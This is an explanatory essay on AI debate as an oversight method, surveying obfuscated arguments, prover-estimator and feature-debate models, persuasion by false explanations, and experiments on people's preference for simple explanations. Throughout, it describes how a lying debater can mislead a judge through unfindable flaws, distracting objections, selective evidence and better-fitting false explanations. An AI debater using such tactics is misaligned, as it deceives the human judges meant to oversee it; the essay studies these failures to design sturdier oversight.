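Splitting a claim into parts can hide errors about how the parts interact. Prime counting avoids this problem because the counts for the two halves add up to the total. Irving and colleagues write that debate handles evidence well when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they aren't sure what happens otherwise. The effect of a rent cap, for example, depends on how landlords, builders and tenants respond to one another, so a debater can be right about each group separately and wrong about the result. The opponent then has to attack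 the debater's account of how the groups interact, which may be the part the judge finds hardest to follow.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The prime-counting game also depends on Bob knowing which half of the range contains the lie. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people in which honest debaters often lacked this kind of knowledge. They debated physics questions about things like icebergs, a circular train track, and a ball on a string. Judges had to answer five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they could follow an argument but couldn't answer the debated questions themselves.

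Early on, liars got away with making ambiguous statements and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano introduced a rule called cross-examination to prevent this. With AI debaters, the system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy hasn't seen which part of the argument the debate went into next. The liar must either settle every detail in advance or risk giving inconsistent answers. The experiments used human debaters, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the name cross-examination, but for having one debater point to a single step of the other's computation.

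Cross-examination didn't stop another tactic, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the false step. For example, a fast test shows that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. The liar claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. Splitting the range again leads to the same problem. If the honest debater guesses at each of 20 splits, the chance of picking the false statement every time is about one in a million.

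The honest debater can argue that the test works, so the conclusion must be wrong. The liar can answer that the proof of the test must contain a mistake, even though nobody has found it. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. But they found the two sides harder to tell apart in physics.

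They also describe a general method for defending a false claim F. The liar picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of those assertions is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The liar then defends each assertion in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 assertions and only one is false. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the liar's story never changes.

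A liar can use such an argument to defend a popular one-sentence claim. For example, if the opponent objects that a rent cap doesn't add any homes, the liar might present a housing model with a thousand assumptions and conclude from it that cities with rent caps build more. The opponent may know from experience that this conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the bad assumption before the debate ends.

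Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct arguments like these for every physics question they were studying. They published examples rather than win rates, so it isn't clear how often the tactic would succeed. One reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Another doubted that most bad arguments work this way, arguing that false beliefs come in sets that support one another and that people with different worldviews wouldn't agree that each step is valid. That fairly describes how many people argue about immigration or tariffs, and it means the judge's prior beliefs are again the problem.

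The discovery made Barnes and Christiano much less optimistic about what debate could verify. They had hoped to use it for any conclusion with an argument that people could follow one step at a time, even an exponentially long one. They now believed that if debaters have limited computing power, one can trust debate for little more than conclusions whose arguments a debater could write out and have checked in full. An expert may justifiably be 90% sure of something from long experience with similar cases, but have no argument short enough for a layperson to check this way.

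### Asking for estimates

One solution, used in a 2024 version of debate, is to make Alice write out the whole argument in advance, but this loses the advantage of following a single path. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single path but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely each answer is.
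2. Alice divides the question into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until the judge can decide what is left.

If Alice correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, she earns a reward proportional to his error. Before the last round, Bob's new estimates are checked for consistency with his previous ones. In the last round, his estimate is compared with the judge's answer.

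Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does this again, his estimate is off by about one point in the next round. She gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself. But an honest Alice who knows which subclaims are true can choose the one that Bob underestimates most.

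Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable in a sense they define, receives an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Here d is the number of rounds, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. They also prove that, against any Alice, some Bob can limit her average payoff to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying lowers the limit. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows roughly eightfold for each extra subclaim per round, so in practice Alice would have to divide each claim into only a few parts.

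Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, which makes ρ equal to 4. If a conclusion needs all 20 steps of a chain, one error anywhere can overturn it and ρ is 20. (The first version of the proof contained an error in how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as authors.)

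An honest Alice may lose if her only argument is unstable, because the rules can't distinguish her from a liar with an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, but it brings back part of Tyre's complaint that a long chain gives the honest side more to defend.

### How much depends on one step

The guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions, so a debater could still lie successfully on a few. Bob's best strategy may also depend on Alice's. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a simpler game that works for every question, in which honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

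Their example is a claim that most of the 99 papers in some field support a conclusion. If Alice says that 66 papers support it, Bob picks one of the 66 at random and the debate moves to that paper. For Alice's conclusion to be false, at least 17 of the 66 must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one, even if he doesn't know which they are. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single false one would overturn it, and Bob would probably miss it. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and she loses.

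If Alice's answer is wrong, each debate has a probability of at least 1/ρ^d of exposing her. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64, so repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly expose her. Checking everything would require examining 99^3 items, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do substantially better using only the judge's answers to questions, without information about how the judge reaches them.

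The saving disappears when every step in a chain must hold. Splitting the chain in half gives a ρ of 2 in each round, and ten rounds cover 1,024 steps, so the chance of catching a lie is one in 1,024, no better than checking steps at random. A true explanation of rent control with 20 steps is short enough to check completely, so the rule needn't hurt it. But debate couldn't settle an argument with a million necessary steps, even if every step were true.

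*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and has a single prover convince the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this requires everyone to agree beforehand on the exact computation the prover must carry out. A question about housing policy, for example, has no such agreed computation.

None of these protocols corrects a judge's mistaken beliefs. Li and colleagues define the judge's answer to the last small question as the truth. The proofs guarantee that a debate reaches the conclusion the judge's own answers would support if somebody could collect all of them. If the judge believes that landlords are hiding thousands of empty apartments, an argument for rent control that needs only that belief is short, stable and successful.

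### Length as a clue

Distrusting long arguments would help a judge against the housing model with a thousand assumptions, but it would also hurt many honest debaters. Barnes and Christiano drew partial diagrams of honest arguments about physics problems, and the diagrams had around 30 parts with less than half of each argument filled in. The largest disagreement over a final step was only between 96% and nearly 100%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

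The opposite rule, distrusting short arguments, would lead a judge to doubt Hobbhahn's slogans about tariffs and immigrants, but also the opponent's reply that a rent cap builds no homes. A judge would do better to ask how much of the conclusion would still hold if one step were false, which has little to do with the argument's length. For example, an argument that most of 99 papers agree is longer if it relies on 66 papers than if it relies on 50, but the longer argument still holds if one of its papers is bad, while the shorter one fails.

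## Game models in which the true side needs more moves

An argument that depends on every one of its steps is easy to undermine and takes a long time to present. Kovařík and Carey (*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, 2019) worked out what can happen when the judge stops listening before the honest debater has finished. In their simplest game, the debaters can only show the judge facts, one at a time. They can't summarize an argument or split it in half, as Alice did when she counted primes, so a debater whose answer depends on many facts can run out of moves.

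### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey call this game feature debate. A world is an endless list of features, each a number from 0 to 1, and a yes-or-no fact is a feature that can only be 0 or 1. The answer to the question is the value of some function f of the features, and this value also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and values in between work like probabilities. The idea comes from the handwritten-digit game of Irving and colleagues, where the features were pixels.

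1. Both debaters see the whole world and give their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
2. A coin toss decides who speaks first. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed N.
3. The judge, who has patience for only these 2N pieces of evidence, works out the average value of f over all the worlds that fit them. Call this final belief b.
4. The debater who answered a₁ scores |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, and the other debater scores the same number with the opposite sign.

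The winner is the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief. Kovařík and Carey assume that neither debater lies about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check any single feature. A debater can therefore mislead the judge only by choosing which features to reveal.

The judge starts with accurate probabilities and correctly applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. But the judge naively treats the revealed features as if they had come up by chance, even though two rivals chose them.

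Proposition 9 of the paper shows that the truth wins whenever f depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. Proposition 10 shows that debate can fail with just one more feature. For some questions that depend on N + 1 features, the error in the worst world is 1, the largest possible, and for others the error averages 1/2 over all worlds.

The error can reach 1. Suppose a machine works only if N + 1 dials all point to exactly 1. The judge thinks each dial could point anywhere from 0 to 1, so the chance that an unseen dial points to exactly 1 is zero. Until every dial is revealed, the judge is certain that the machine doesn't work. The honest debater has only N moves and the liar won't reveal the remaining dial, so if the machine does work, the judge reaches the wrong answer.

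### Five conditions and three moves

Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs a more complex argument than the other. Suppose the judge asks whether a new zoning law in the invented city will lead to more homes. It will only if five conditions hold: there is land to build on, builders can borrow money, there are enough construction workers, the water supply can serve new buildings, and no court has blocked the law. All five hold, so the true answer is 1. The judge gives each condition an independent 1/2 chance, so the judge's starting belief is 1/32.

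Each debater has three moves. The honest debater reveals three of the conditions, while the liar reveals irrelevant facts, such as the mayor's age. Two conditions remain unknown, so the judge ends up giving the law a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of succeeding, even though every relevant fact in the debate was favorable.

| Moves per side | Judge's final belief | Best yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | No |
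| 2 | 1/8 | No |
| 3 | 1/4 | No |
| 4 | 1/2 | Either |
| 5 | 1 | Yes |

A debater who can work this out in advance won't answer 1. Suppose one debater tries to raise the judge's belief and the other tries to lower it. The belief may end up higher if the debater raising it speaks last than if the other does. By Lemma 8, the best answers are exactly those between these two final beliefs, inclusive, regardless of the truth. Here the belief ends at 1/4 in either order, so 1/4 is the only best answer.

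A debater who answers 1 against an opponent's 1/4 scores |1/4 − 1/4| − |1/4 − 1|, or −3/4. Both debaters therefore answer 1/4, though both know the truth is 1. If the rules allow only yes or no, both answer no, because a debater who honestly answers yes against a no scores 1/4 − 3/4, or −1/2. Since the debaters agree, the judge never hears anyone defend the true answer.

This can happen even if neither debater likes deception, because both want only to win. With five moves each, the same calculation would lead them both to tell the truth. Experiments are needed to find out what trained AI models choose.

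If the judge's probabilities are right, this failure is rare, because all five conditions hold in only one world in 32. In the other 31, at least one condition fails, so the true answer is no and an honest debater can prove it in one move. The error averaged over all worlds is 3/4 × 1/32, or about 2%. But Kovařík and Carey note that such failures might become the norm if the judge is biased. If all five conditions held in half of the cities that passed such a law, this judge would lean toward the wrong answer for half of them.

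More moves would correct even a badly biased judge. A judge who gave each condition only a 1/10 chance would give the true side a probability of 1/100 after three moves, but 1 after five, because no conditions would be left to guess. This assumes that the judge accepts each fact once the honest debater reveals it, which someone with firm opinions about housing might not do.

The side arguing that all five conditions hold needs five moves, whether or not it is honest. If the city is short of water and a liar claims that the law will lead to more homes, the honest debater only has to reveal the shortage. One move can also refute Hobbhahn's slogan about rent control if the slogan is true only when several things are true at once. Feature debate therefore supports Tyre when a liar attacks a complex true answer, and Shah when an honest debater attacks a popular falsehood.

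### When the last speaker wins

Some questions are hard for both sides. Suppose a lamp has ten switches, and flipping any one of them toggles the lamp. The lamp was off last night, and the judge thinks each switch has a 1% chance of having been flipped since. In fact someone flipped all ten, so the lamp is off again.

One debater reveals that the fourth switch was flipped. The judge assumes that nobody touched the others and becomes more than 90% sure that the lamp is on. The opponent then reveals that the seventh switch was flipped too, and the judge becomes equally sure that the lamp is off. If each debater has three moves, the last speaker can always leave the judge at least 90% sure of whichever answer they prefer. If the judge instead gave each switch a 50% chance of having been flipped, the judge's belief that the lamp is on would stay at 1/2 until the debaters had revealed all ten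 switches, and both debaters would do best to answer 1/2. Kovařík and Carey use a question of this type to get the average error of 1/2 in Proposition 10.

One proposed test for failing debates uses the advantage of speaking last. If reversing the order of speakers changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth, because the true answer can't be close to two very different final beliefs. If the two beliefs are a distance δ apart, at least one is off by δ/2 or more.

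The test works for the lamp, where the gap is more than 0.8. It doesn't work for the zoning law, where the judge ends at 1/4 in either order, so the gap is zero even though the error is 3/4. A designer who sees no advantage in speaking last therefore doesn't know whether the honest debater had time to finish.

### Cheap objections

A liar can also use up the honest debater's moves. Kovařík and Carey call this distracting evidence. They add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to the question. At first neither affects the judge's belief, because the judge doesn't expect the problem to arise. When the liar reveals the problem, the belief drops to 0 and stays there until the honest debater uses a move to reveal the fix. If the fix has several parts, the honest debater needs several moves to answer a single objection.

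Suppose the honest debater has five moves and needs two to show that more building would lower rents. The liar brings up the tower on Mill Street, and a full answer takes three facts about rents and empty homes on other streets, which uses the other three moves. If the liar then mentions a tower on Oak Street that takes another three facts to explain, the honest debater needs eight moves and loses, while the liar has used only two.

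In general, if the case itself takes K moves and the liar has d objections that each take k moves to answer, the honest debater needs K + dk moves. The liar doesn't have to say anything false, so checking each statement wouldn't help. Shah's rule of a single line of attack would help, because the liar would have to stop at Mill Street and the honest debater would finish on the fifth move. A longer debate would help too, but the designer would have to know roughly how many such objections exist.

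### Evidence that adds up

Such tricks aren't available when each fact bears on the answer separately, as the pros and cons of a car roughly do. If the facts are statistically independent once the answer is fixed, each one multiplies the odds of yes by the same factor whatever the judge has already heard. Each debater therefore reveals its strongest facts, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. The only optimal answer is the probability the judge reaches after hearing the N strongest facts from each side.

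That probability can still be far from the truth. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and the honest debater has 12 modest findings that each double the odds of yes. The liar has three striking facts that each cut the odds to a quarter. All 15 together give odds of 64 to 1 for yes. But if each side has three moves, the honest debater multiplies the odds by 8 and the liar divides them by 64, so the judge puts the chance of yes at only 11%. The honest debater needs seven moves to pull ahead.

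A judge in this position can at least see that the debate ended too soon. If the debaters reveal their strongest facts first, each side's unheard facts are no stronger than the last one it revealed. A judge who knows there are 15 relevant facts and has heard six can work out that the other nine might easily reverse the result.

The judge can also change the rules to favor whoever has more evidence. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether past minimum wage increases were associated with higher or lower productivity. The politician believes that 32 of 40 past increases point one way and eight the other, but doesn't know which way the 32 point. Two economists argue opposite sides, and the politician has time to check four examples from each. Both can easily find four, so the politician can't tell from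 the examples alone which economist is right.

But the politician can announce in advance a preference for some irrelevant property, such as countries with seven-letter names. The economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit. A more thorough version of the rule ranks every possible set of four examples at random and favors the economist who submits the highest-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from only 70, so the side with less evidence wins about 0.2% of the time.

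This would help an honest debater who has many modest findings, provided the judge can check each one that comes up. It would also help a liar who can find many bad studies that the judge can't tell from good ones. There is also no general recipe for such rules. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is always fast.

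Kovařík and Carey's other favorable case is one in which some features matter much more than others. Each move now reveals only one binary digit of a feature, which halves the range where its value can lie. Suppose the first feature can change f by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on. By Proposition 13, the error is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. If L is 1 and each side has 100 moves, the error is at most 1/1024, even though the debaters have revealed digits of only a few features. (The printed proof drops a factor near the end, so the bound is somewhat weaker for short debates, but it holds for 100 moves.)

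A true explanation in which one cause accounts for most of the outcome can therefore win early, and the debaters can leave the details for later. In the zoning question, however, the fifth condition alone can change the answer from yes to no, so L has to be at least 32, and the guarantee is useless in a short debate.

### Letting the debaters make claims

The honest debater needs five moves for the zoning law, yet Irving and colleagues proved that a short debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. Their debates can be short because a debater can make one claim about many facts. For example, the honest debater could assert that all five conditions hold, and the liar would then have to name one that doesn't. If the liar names the water supply, the judge checks it and finds that the condition holds, so the honest debater wins. The debate would take the same number of moves with 5,000 conditions.

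The lamp isn't much harder. The debaters can halve the row of switches as Alice and Bob halved the range of primes, this time making claims about whether each half has an odd or even number of flips. After at most four splits, the judge has only one switch to look at.

Kovařík and Carey also conclude that the ability to make high-level claims, and to hold debaters to them, seems critical for debate to succeed. They left a full model of such debates to later work.

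A less naive judge could get the right answer without any new rules. If one of the five conditions had failed, the liar could have won by revealing it. The liar talked about the mayor's age instead, so the judge can infer that all five hold. Shah relied on the same inference in his reply to Hobbhahn.

The inference requires an opponent who would know which condition had failed. If the honest debater knows only that one of the five doesn't hold, guessing which one at random exposes the liar one time in five. The chains that Li and colleagues discuss, where every step must hold, present the same difficulty. Feature debate avoids it because both debaters see the whole world.

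### False explanations that fit the record better

Judges in feature debate lack facts but know exactly what each fact means, whereas people often have plenty of facts and no idea how to interpret them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who interpret a record that everyone can already see. It assumes that a listener adopts whichever explanation makes the record most likely.

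In symbols, h is the record, m is an explanation, and μ₀ is what the listener believed beforehand about the unknown state of the world, ω. The explanation gives the record a probability π_m(h | ω) for each possible ω. The listener averages these to get the fit:

Pr(h | m, μ₀) = ∫ π_m(h | ω) dμ₀(ω)

A new explanation replaces the old one if its fit is at least as good.

In their main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. All her companies have in fact had the same chance of success, and the investor starts out thinking that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the true explanation, the probability of her record is 1.7%, and her next company has a 57% chance of success. A persuader who wants the investment says that she changed after her second failure, so only the last three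 companies are relevant to her next one. This raises the probability of the record to 8.3% and the forecast to 80%. The investor has heard the true explanation but adopts the false one because it makes the record about five times as probable.

The false explanation wins here even though it is more complex, with two separate probabilities of success instead of one. But the rule does not always favor complexity. After two failures in a row, a single unknown probability of success fits better than two separate ones, with a likelihood of 1/3 versus 1/4. Schwartzstein and Sunderam therefore give no general reason to expect short falsehoods to win. A true explanation is vulnerable when it attributes much of the record to chance, because a persuader can then find a pattern in the noise.

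Adding a second persuader who argues against the investment removes the exaggerated 80% forecast, but it also keeps the investor from reaching the 57% that the evidence supports. If the investor will consider any explanation, either persuader can say that the entrepreneur's record was bound to turn out exactly as it did, whether or not she is any good. This explanation gives the record a probability of 1, so no other can fit better. But it also makes the record useless for predicting anything, so the investor goes back to the initial forecast of 50%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that this is the only equilibrium when one persuader wants a high forecast and the other wants a low one.

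The proof relies on a tradeoff: the more an explanation changes the listener's beliefs, the worse its best possible fit to the record. For example, an explanation that raises the probability of some state from 20% to 50% multiplies it by 2.5, so its fit can be at most 1/2.5, or 40%. This gives an advantage to a rival who supports what the listener already thinks.

Even a persuader who wants the investor to reach the correct forecast may do better with a false explanation. One false explanation leads to the same 57% forecast as the true one but fits the record 29 times as well. An opponent who can propose any explanation can push the forecast up to 99% if the honest side gives the true explanation, but only to 76% if it gives the false one. A debater rewarded for winning might therefore defend the correct answer with a false explanation.

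These persuaders can offer rival explanations, but they can't tell the listener why a rival's explanation fits so well. In a debate, the opponent could point out that the persuader chose the moment of change after seeing the record. Averaged over the four possible moments, the fit drops from 8.3% to 3.8%, which is still more than twice the fit of the truth. If the opponent can also show that fewer than three in ten entrepreneurs change in this way, the true explanation becomes the more likely one. But this works only if the investor gives some weight to how common such changes are, and in the basic version of the model listeners judge explanations only by fit.

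### Simple worldviews in elections

Events can also sustain belief in a simple false explanation among people who learn from experience. *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism* (Levy, Razin and Young, 2021) models two groups of voters who want the same thing, such as less crime, but disagree about what causes it. The complex group thinks both policing and social programs matter, while the simple group is certain that only policing does. Both groups observe the same results and update their estimates by ordinary regression, but neither reconsiders which causes to include.

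Suppose one unit of either policy reduces crime by one point. The government can afford one unit of a single policy or about 0.71 units of each. The complex group chooses the mixture and reduces crime by 1.41 points, while the simple group spends everything on policing and reduces it by one point.

While the complex group governs, the simple group sees 0.71 units of policing and a reduction of 1.41 points. It attributes the whole reduction to policing, so its estimate of the reduction from one unit of policing rises toward two points, and its members become convinced that the government is wasting money on social programs. Levy and colleagues assume that the group that expects to lose more under its rival's policy turns out in greater numbers and wins. The simple group therefore takes power, and the reduction falls to one point. Its estimate then falls too, and when it drops below 1.41 points,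 the complex group returns to power.

This cycle never ends. In the long run, the simple group governs 1/(1 + τ) of the time, where τ is the factor by which it overestimates the policies it believes in. Here τ is the square root of 2, so the share is about 41%. If social programs worked three times as well as policing, the share would be 24%. The simple group thus governs less than half the time, and less often the more its worldview leaves out, but its supporters keep regaining confidence when their opponents' policies succeed.

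An opponent in a debate could fairly point out that crime fell least when policing was highest. The simple voters see this too and lower their estimate of how much policing helps, but they never consider whether something else was helping, because Levy and colleagues assume that they can't. Debate judges may be just as stubborn about which causes matter, but the model doesn't show that they are.

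In *Political Cycles over Worldviews* (Jehiel and Moisson, 2026), voters can change their worldview, but not all of them can follow every worldview on offer. A worldview sorts situations and policies into categories and predicts how well each category will turn out. A voter of level k can check only worldviews with at most k categories. Of the candidates' worldviews that they can check, voters choose the one that best fits past results, and they stay home if they can check neither. An incumbent has to keep the same worldview, while a challenger can choose any.

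Suppose 30% of voters are at level 1, 30% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and 20% at level 4. A challenger with two categories fits the data better than an incumbent with one, and wins 70% to 30%. The next challenger offers three categories and wins 40% to 30%, while the level 1 voters stay home. Offering four categories would then attract only 20%, so the next challenger goes back to a single category and wins 60% to 40%, with the votes of everyone who couldn't follow the incumbent.

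With only one category, policy appears to make no difference to future results, so the winner chooses whatever costs least now. Jehiel and Moisson mention sharp increases in tariffs and rent controls as examples of policies that such worldviews lead to, but they don't test this. They also show that neither more complex worldviews nor a more sophisticated electorate always produces better policies.

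A debate with a single judge has no group of voters who can't follow the incumbent. If the judge can check both explanations, the one that fits the evidence better wins, even if it has many more categories. The simplest explanation beats a better one only when the judge can't check the better one, and even then an opponent could show the judge a case where the simple explanation gives the wrong result, which no politician in this model can do.

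## Experiments on whether people prefer simple explanations

Jehiel and Moisson assume that voters choose whichever explanation best fits past results, as long as they can check it. Psychologists have tested which explanations people prefer by asking them to choose between two explanations of the same facts or to rate a single one. Nobody argues against the explanations, so the experiments measure only a judge's preference before any rebuttal. In most of the experiments, an explanation counts as simple if it names few causes. Hobbhahn's slogans about tariffs and immigrants are simple in this sense, but they are also short and familiar, and people who prefer one-cause explanations may not care whether an explanation is short or familiar.

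### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked university students to choose the most satisfying explanation for an alien's two symptoms, purple spots and sore minttels (an invented body part). Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. In the first experiment, which had 48 students, 96% of those who got this problem without any numbers chose Tritchet's syndrome over the combination of the other two diseases.

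That is a reasonable choice, because if all three diseases are equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one than two. In the second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome affected 50 in every version. In the most extreme version, 610 aliens had Morad's disease and 620 had a Humel infection, so about 504 would have both if the diseases occur independently. Having both was therefore ten times as likely as having Tritchet's syndrome, but 39% of the students still chose Tritchet's syndrome as the explanation.

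A third experiment, with 108 students, replaced the numbers with pictures of healthy and sick aliens. The last column of the table shows the share of students who would choose one disease if their choices matched the odds.

| Odds of one disease against two | Chose one disease, with numbers | Chose one disease, with pictures | Share matching the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 96% | 94% |
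| 9:10 | 89% | 59% | 47% |
| 2:3 | 61% | – | 40% |
| 1:2 | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| 1:10 | 39% | 41% | 9% |

Each percentage comes from only 18 students in the second experiment and 27 in the third, so the figures are rough. Lombrozo fitted a curve to all the results of the second experiment and found that the students behaved as if the simple explanation started out about four times as likely as the complex one (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). Apart from this initial preference, they used the frequencies about as well as they should have. With pictures, the ratio fell to about two to one.

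A judge who favors one-cause explanations four to one would give a simple false explanation an 80% chance of being true before hearing any evidence. Evidence that is eight times as likely if that explanation is false would lower the chance to 33%. An honest debater with good evidence can therefore overcome a large initial disadvantage if the judge weighs the evidence fairly.

The picture experiment gives some reason to doubt that the judge will. After choosing an explanation, the students estimated how common each disease was. The true figure for Tritchet's syndrome was about 7%. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, students who had chosen Tritchet's syndrome put the figure at 19% on average, and the others put it at 8%. When it was ten times as likely, the estimates were 29% and 10%, although this second difference, taken alone, could be due to chance. The two groups' estimates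 for the other two diseases did not differ in this way. Lombrozo thinks that committing to the simple explanation distorted the students' memory of what they had seen. Similarly, a judge who decides early that greedy landlords cause high rents may later remember more evidence of greed than anyone presented.

People's preference for simple explanations may have little to do with truth. Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports seven experiments by Ori Friedman and colleagues, with 2,820 participants. Participants judged simple and complex ways of producing an outcome, either as explanations of why it happened or as methods for making it happen. They preferred the simple ones in both cases, so the researchers suggest that people just prefer to reach goals efficiently. But Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* points out that participants would accept extra causes when they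 had certain kinds of probability information.

How simple an explanation is also depends on which causes are counted. In an example from *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Chris is exhausted and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would explain both symptoms with one cause, while insomnia and a poor appetite would be two causes. If depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite, the explanation would name three causes but leave only one unexplained, and later researchers usually measure simplicity by the number of unexplained causes. By that measure, the true account of a rent cap can be simple too. A cap makes rental housing less profitable, so owners build less of it, and tenants have fewer homes to choose from. This chain has several steps but starts from one cause, so Lombrozo's results don't imply that people will dislike it for being long.

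### Everyday questions

The students could not apply their knowledge of the real world to the alien diseases. Zemla and colleagues (2017) got a different result with ordinary questions, and Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) tried to reconcile the two results in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*.

Zemla and colleagues had 235 people rate 24 answers from Reddit to questions about history, law, health and social policy. Answers that named more separate causes got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.64, and so did longer answers, with a correlation of 0.60. The number of steps between a cause and its effect made almost no difference. Good writers might give more reasons, so a second experiment with 90 people controlled what the answers contained. One question was why China's population hadn't fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic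 minorities and rural families, and the other was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fine. Some participants read one of these answers and others read both joined together. Across six such questions, 75 of the 90 people gave the joined answers higher ratings on average.

Part of the disagreement with Lombrozo comes from the task. Her students had to choose between rival explanations, and adding a disease made an explanation less probable. China's population can keep growing for several reasons at once, so readers can accept a second reason without giving up the first. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults on three arrangements of causes and effects. The preference for simplicity was strongest when people chose between one cause and two causes to explain two separate effects, as in the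 alien problem. It was modest when the explanations covered a single effect that two causes could jointly produce. In the third arrangement, people preferred the complex explanation.

Neither result applies directly to debate, because a judge chooses between competing explanations, as Lombrozo's students did, but often on topics like those Zemla and colleagues used.

Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They told 286 people about events such as a university having a great year. Some read one sign of its success, such as a high place in a national ranking. Others read three, including strong job figures for graduates and a promising new class. Participants rated how complex a satisfying explanation would have to be on a nine-point scale. The average was 4.95 for one sign and 5.59 for three, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.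 Lim and Oppenheimer also write that Lombrozo's students switched to the complex explanation only when it was ten times as likely, but Lombrozo's own estimate of the simple explanation's head start was about four.

The result held up when Lim and Oppenheimer kept the number of details the same and varied whether the news was mixed. The 253 people in the experiment thought a mix of good and bad news called for a more complex explanation than news that was all good or all bad (an average of 5.67 versus 5.15). A longer description of the event therefore can't account for the whole effect.

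When 201 other people wrote their own explanations, they used about 31 words for the complex events and 26 for the simple ones. They named about 1.3 causes in both cases, so the extra words only added detail. Lim and Oppenheimer then had 523 people rate a selection of these explanations. These people found more complex explanations more satisfying, especially for complex events. For each extra point of complexity on a ten-point scale, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points if the event was complex and 0.24 if it was simple.

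An honest debater might use this by describing the housing shortage in more detail. If rents have risen, new building has stalled, and young families are leaving the city, a slogan about greedy landlords may seem inadequate. But the liar can respond by also blaming foreign buyers and speculators, and a judge who likes explanations with several causes will like this one too, even though it is false.

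### Likely beforehand and a good fit afterwards

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, explain the mixed results by distinguishing an explanation's prior probability (how likely it was before anyone saw the evidence) from its fit (how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true). Listeners in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's basic model consider only fit.

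Suppose a plane crashed because either its landing system failed, or both its wings and its engine did. If each of the three parts has an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the first explanation starts out 1,000 times as likely as the second. Now suppose that black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. If a landing system failure comes with both smoke and a crash only once in 10,000 cases, but the double failure always does, the complex explanation becomes ten times as likely as the simple one.

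People rarely know the numerical values of an explanation's prior probability or its fit to the evidence. Johnson and colleagues argue that people roughly estimate both from the number of causes, taking fewer causes as a sign of higher prior probability and more causes as a sign of better fit. They call these rules opponent heuristics because the first favors simple explanations and the second favors complex ones.

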